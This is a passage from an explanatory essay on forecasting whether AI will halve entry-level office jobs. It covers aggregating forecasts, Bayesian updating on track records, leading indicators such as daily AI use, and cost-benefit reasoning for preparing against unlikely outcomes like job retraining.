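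Metaculus combines forecasts with a median that gives recent ones more weight. A median is less sensitive than a mean to one extreme answer. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project pushed the average away from 50%, reasoning that each forecaster knew only part of the relevant information. This adjustment works less well when everyone has read the same articles.

For the claim about entry-level jobs, the chain gave 24% and past errors gave 20%. Amodei's record is too thin to give a figure, but if he had the invented forecaster's ratio of 2, his prediction would raise a 10% prior to 18%. The three figures are close, but they all rest on invented numbers or very few cases, so it is safer to treat them as one estimate of about 21%.

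- An economist puts the chance at 5%. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress only a 14% chance, and Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist expected unemployment of 5 to 6% in 2030 in every scenario.
- An AI researcher who accepts the November forecasts of superhuman AI by 2027 puts it at 50%.

The three estimates have a mean of 25% and a median of 21%. Someone who finds either person much more convincing could move towards that person's estimate, but for everyone else 20% to 25% is reasonable. Amodei's claim is therefore unlikely to come true by its deadline, but the chance is far too high to dismiss.

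Averaging forecasts only makes sense if they answer the same question at about the same time. On a Metaculus question that opened in July 2025, forecasters at one point gave a 34% chance that graduate unemployment would reach 20% for three months before 2030. In December 2026, the site's forecast for new graduates' unemployment in 2030 had a median of 9.5% and a 25% chance of exceeding 11.7%. The two are hard to reconcile unless forecasters expected a brief spike before 2030 or changed their minds in between. Their average would not be a forecast for either question. Even the lower forecast is well above the trend. The rate has risen from 3.7% to 5.4% since 2018, according to Metaculus' *What will the unemployment rate among new graduates be*, and the same pace would take it to only about 6.5% by 2030.

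### What would change the estimate

An estimate is more useful if the person making it says in advance what evidence would change it. If employment fell at a constant rate and halved by May 2030, it would be about 30% below its May 2025 level by the end of 2027. At the existing rate of decline, it would be about 15% below. Suppose a 30% fall by then is four times as likely if jobs are going to halve as if they aren't. Someone who had put the chance of halving at 20% should then raise it to 50% after seeing such a fall. A fall of 15% or less should lower the estimate.

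Adoption is an earlier sign. According to Metaculus, 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, and forecasters expect that about 52% will in 2030. If daily use passed 50% in 2028, the second number in the chain would look too low.

When Metaculus asked forecasters to suppose that AI stops improving, they expected American employment to be 0.9% higher in 2030 than in 2025, instead of 0.9% lower. Slightly different groups answered the two questions, but the gap suggests they think further progress in AI will make employment in 2030 about 2% lower than it would otherwise be. A long pause in AI's progress should therefore lower the estimate for entry-level jobs as well.

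### When the record may not apply

A forecaster who was good at predicting office vacancy may not be good at predicting AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts can't have a track record on artificial general intelligence, because it doesn't exist yet, and that rewording a question can change their answers substantially. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Metaculus warns that its questions on jobs have longer time horizons than most of those it has scored.

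This is a reason to move the likelihood ratio towards 1 rather than to ignore the record. The earlier forecaster says "yes" 80% of the time when the event happens and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose there is an even chance that this skill doesn't carry over, and that without it the forecaster says "yes" 60% of the time whether or not the event happens. The average rates are then 70% and 50%, the ratio is 1.4, and a prior of 10% rises to 13% instead of 18%.

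Discounting confident claims can also become a habit of expecting no change, which is itself a forecast and sometimes a bad one. Someone with this habit would have missed the shift to home working in 2020 and much of AI's recent progress. The habit often starts with rounding low probabilities down to zero. Someone who gives five unrelated claims a 20% chance each, but treats all five as false, has a 67% chance of being wrong about at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). The same tests should apply to people who confidently predict little change. An economist who predicts every year that technology won't reduce employment will usually be right, but we learn very little from each repetition.

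### Preparing for something unlikely

Someone can think an event unlikely and still prepare for it. Preparation is worthwhile if

cost < probability × harm avoided

Suppose a retraining scheme costs $10 billion, would prevent $100 billion of harm if entry-level office jobs halved, and would be useless otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of the jobs halving is above 10%. An official who puts that chance at 20% should support the scheme, even while expecting the jobs not to halve.

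Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, said on a panel with Philip Tetlock at Harvard Kennedy School that bad events will happen, and that disaster planners succeed if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. A planner can use that standard without knowing which disaster will come next.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also treated the two questions separately. Although they expected growth to stay close to its usual rate, 71.8% of them supported more job retraining. They estimated that if AI progress was rapid, retraining would keep about 2.76 million more people in the labor force in 2030, but they put the chance that the government would adopt the policy at only 10%.

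Anthropic has also put money into preparation, committing $200 million to research on public policies and $150 million to fellowships for people early in their careers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out these commitments, describes its proposed policies as a way to buy time. Anthropic (2026) considers outcomes that range from modest growth to collapsing wages, and Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* quotes the company as expecting some displacement, "though we cannot say how much". The spending is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic thinks the worst outcomes are likely, since people also buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

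Preparations that are harder to undo also require more confidence in the forecast. A city can end a small retraining pilot after a year if the predicted job losses don't come. A hospital system that had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have needed years to recover.
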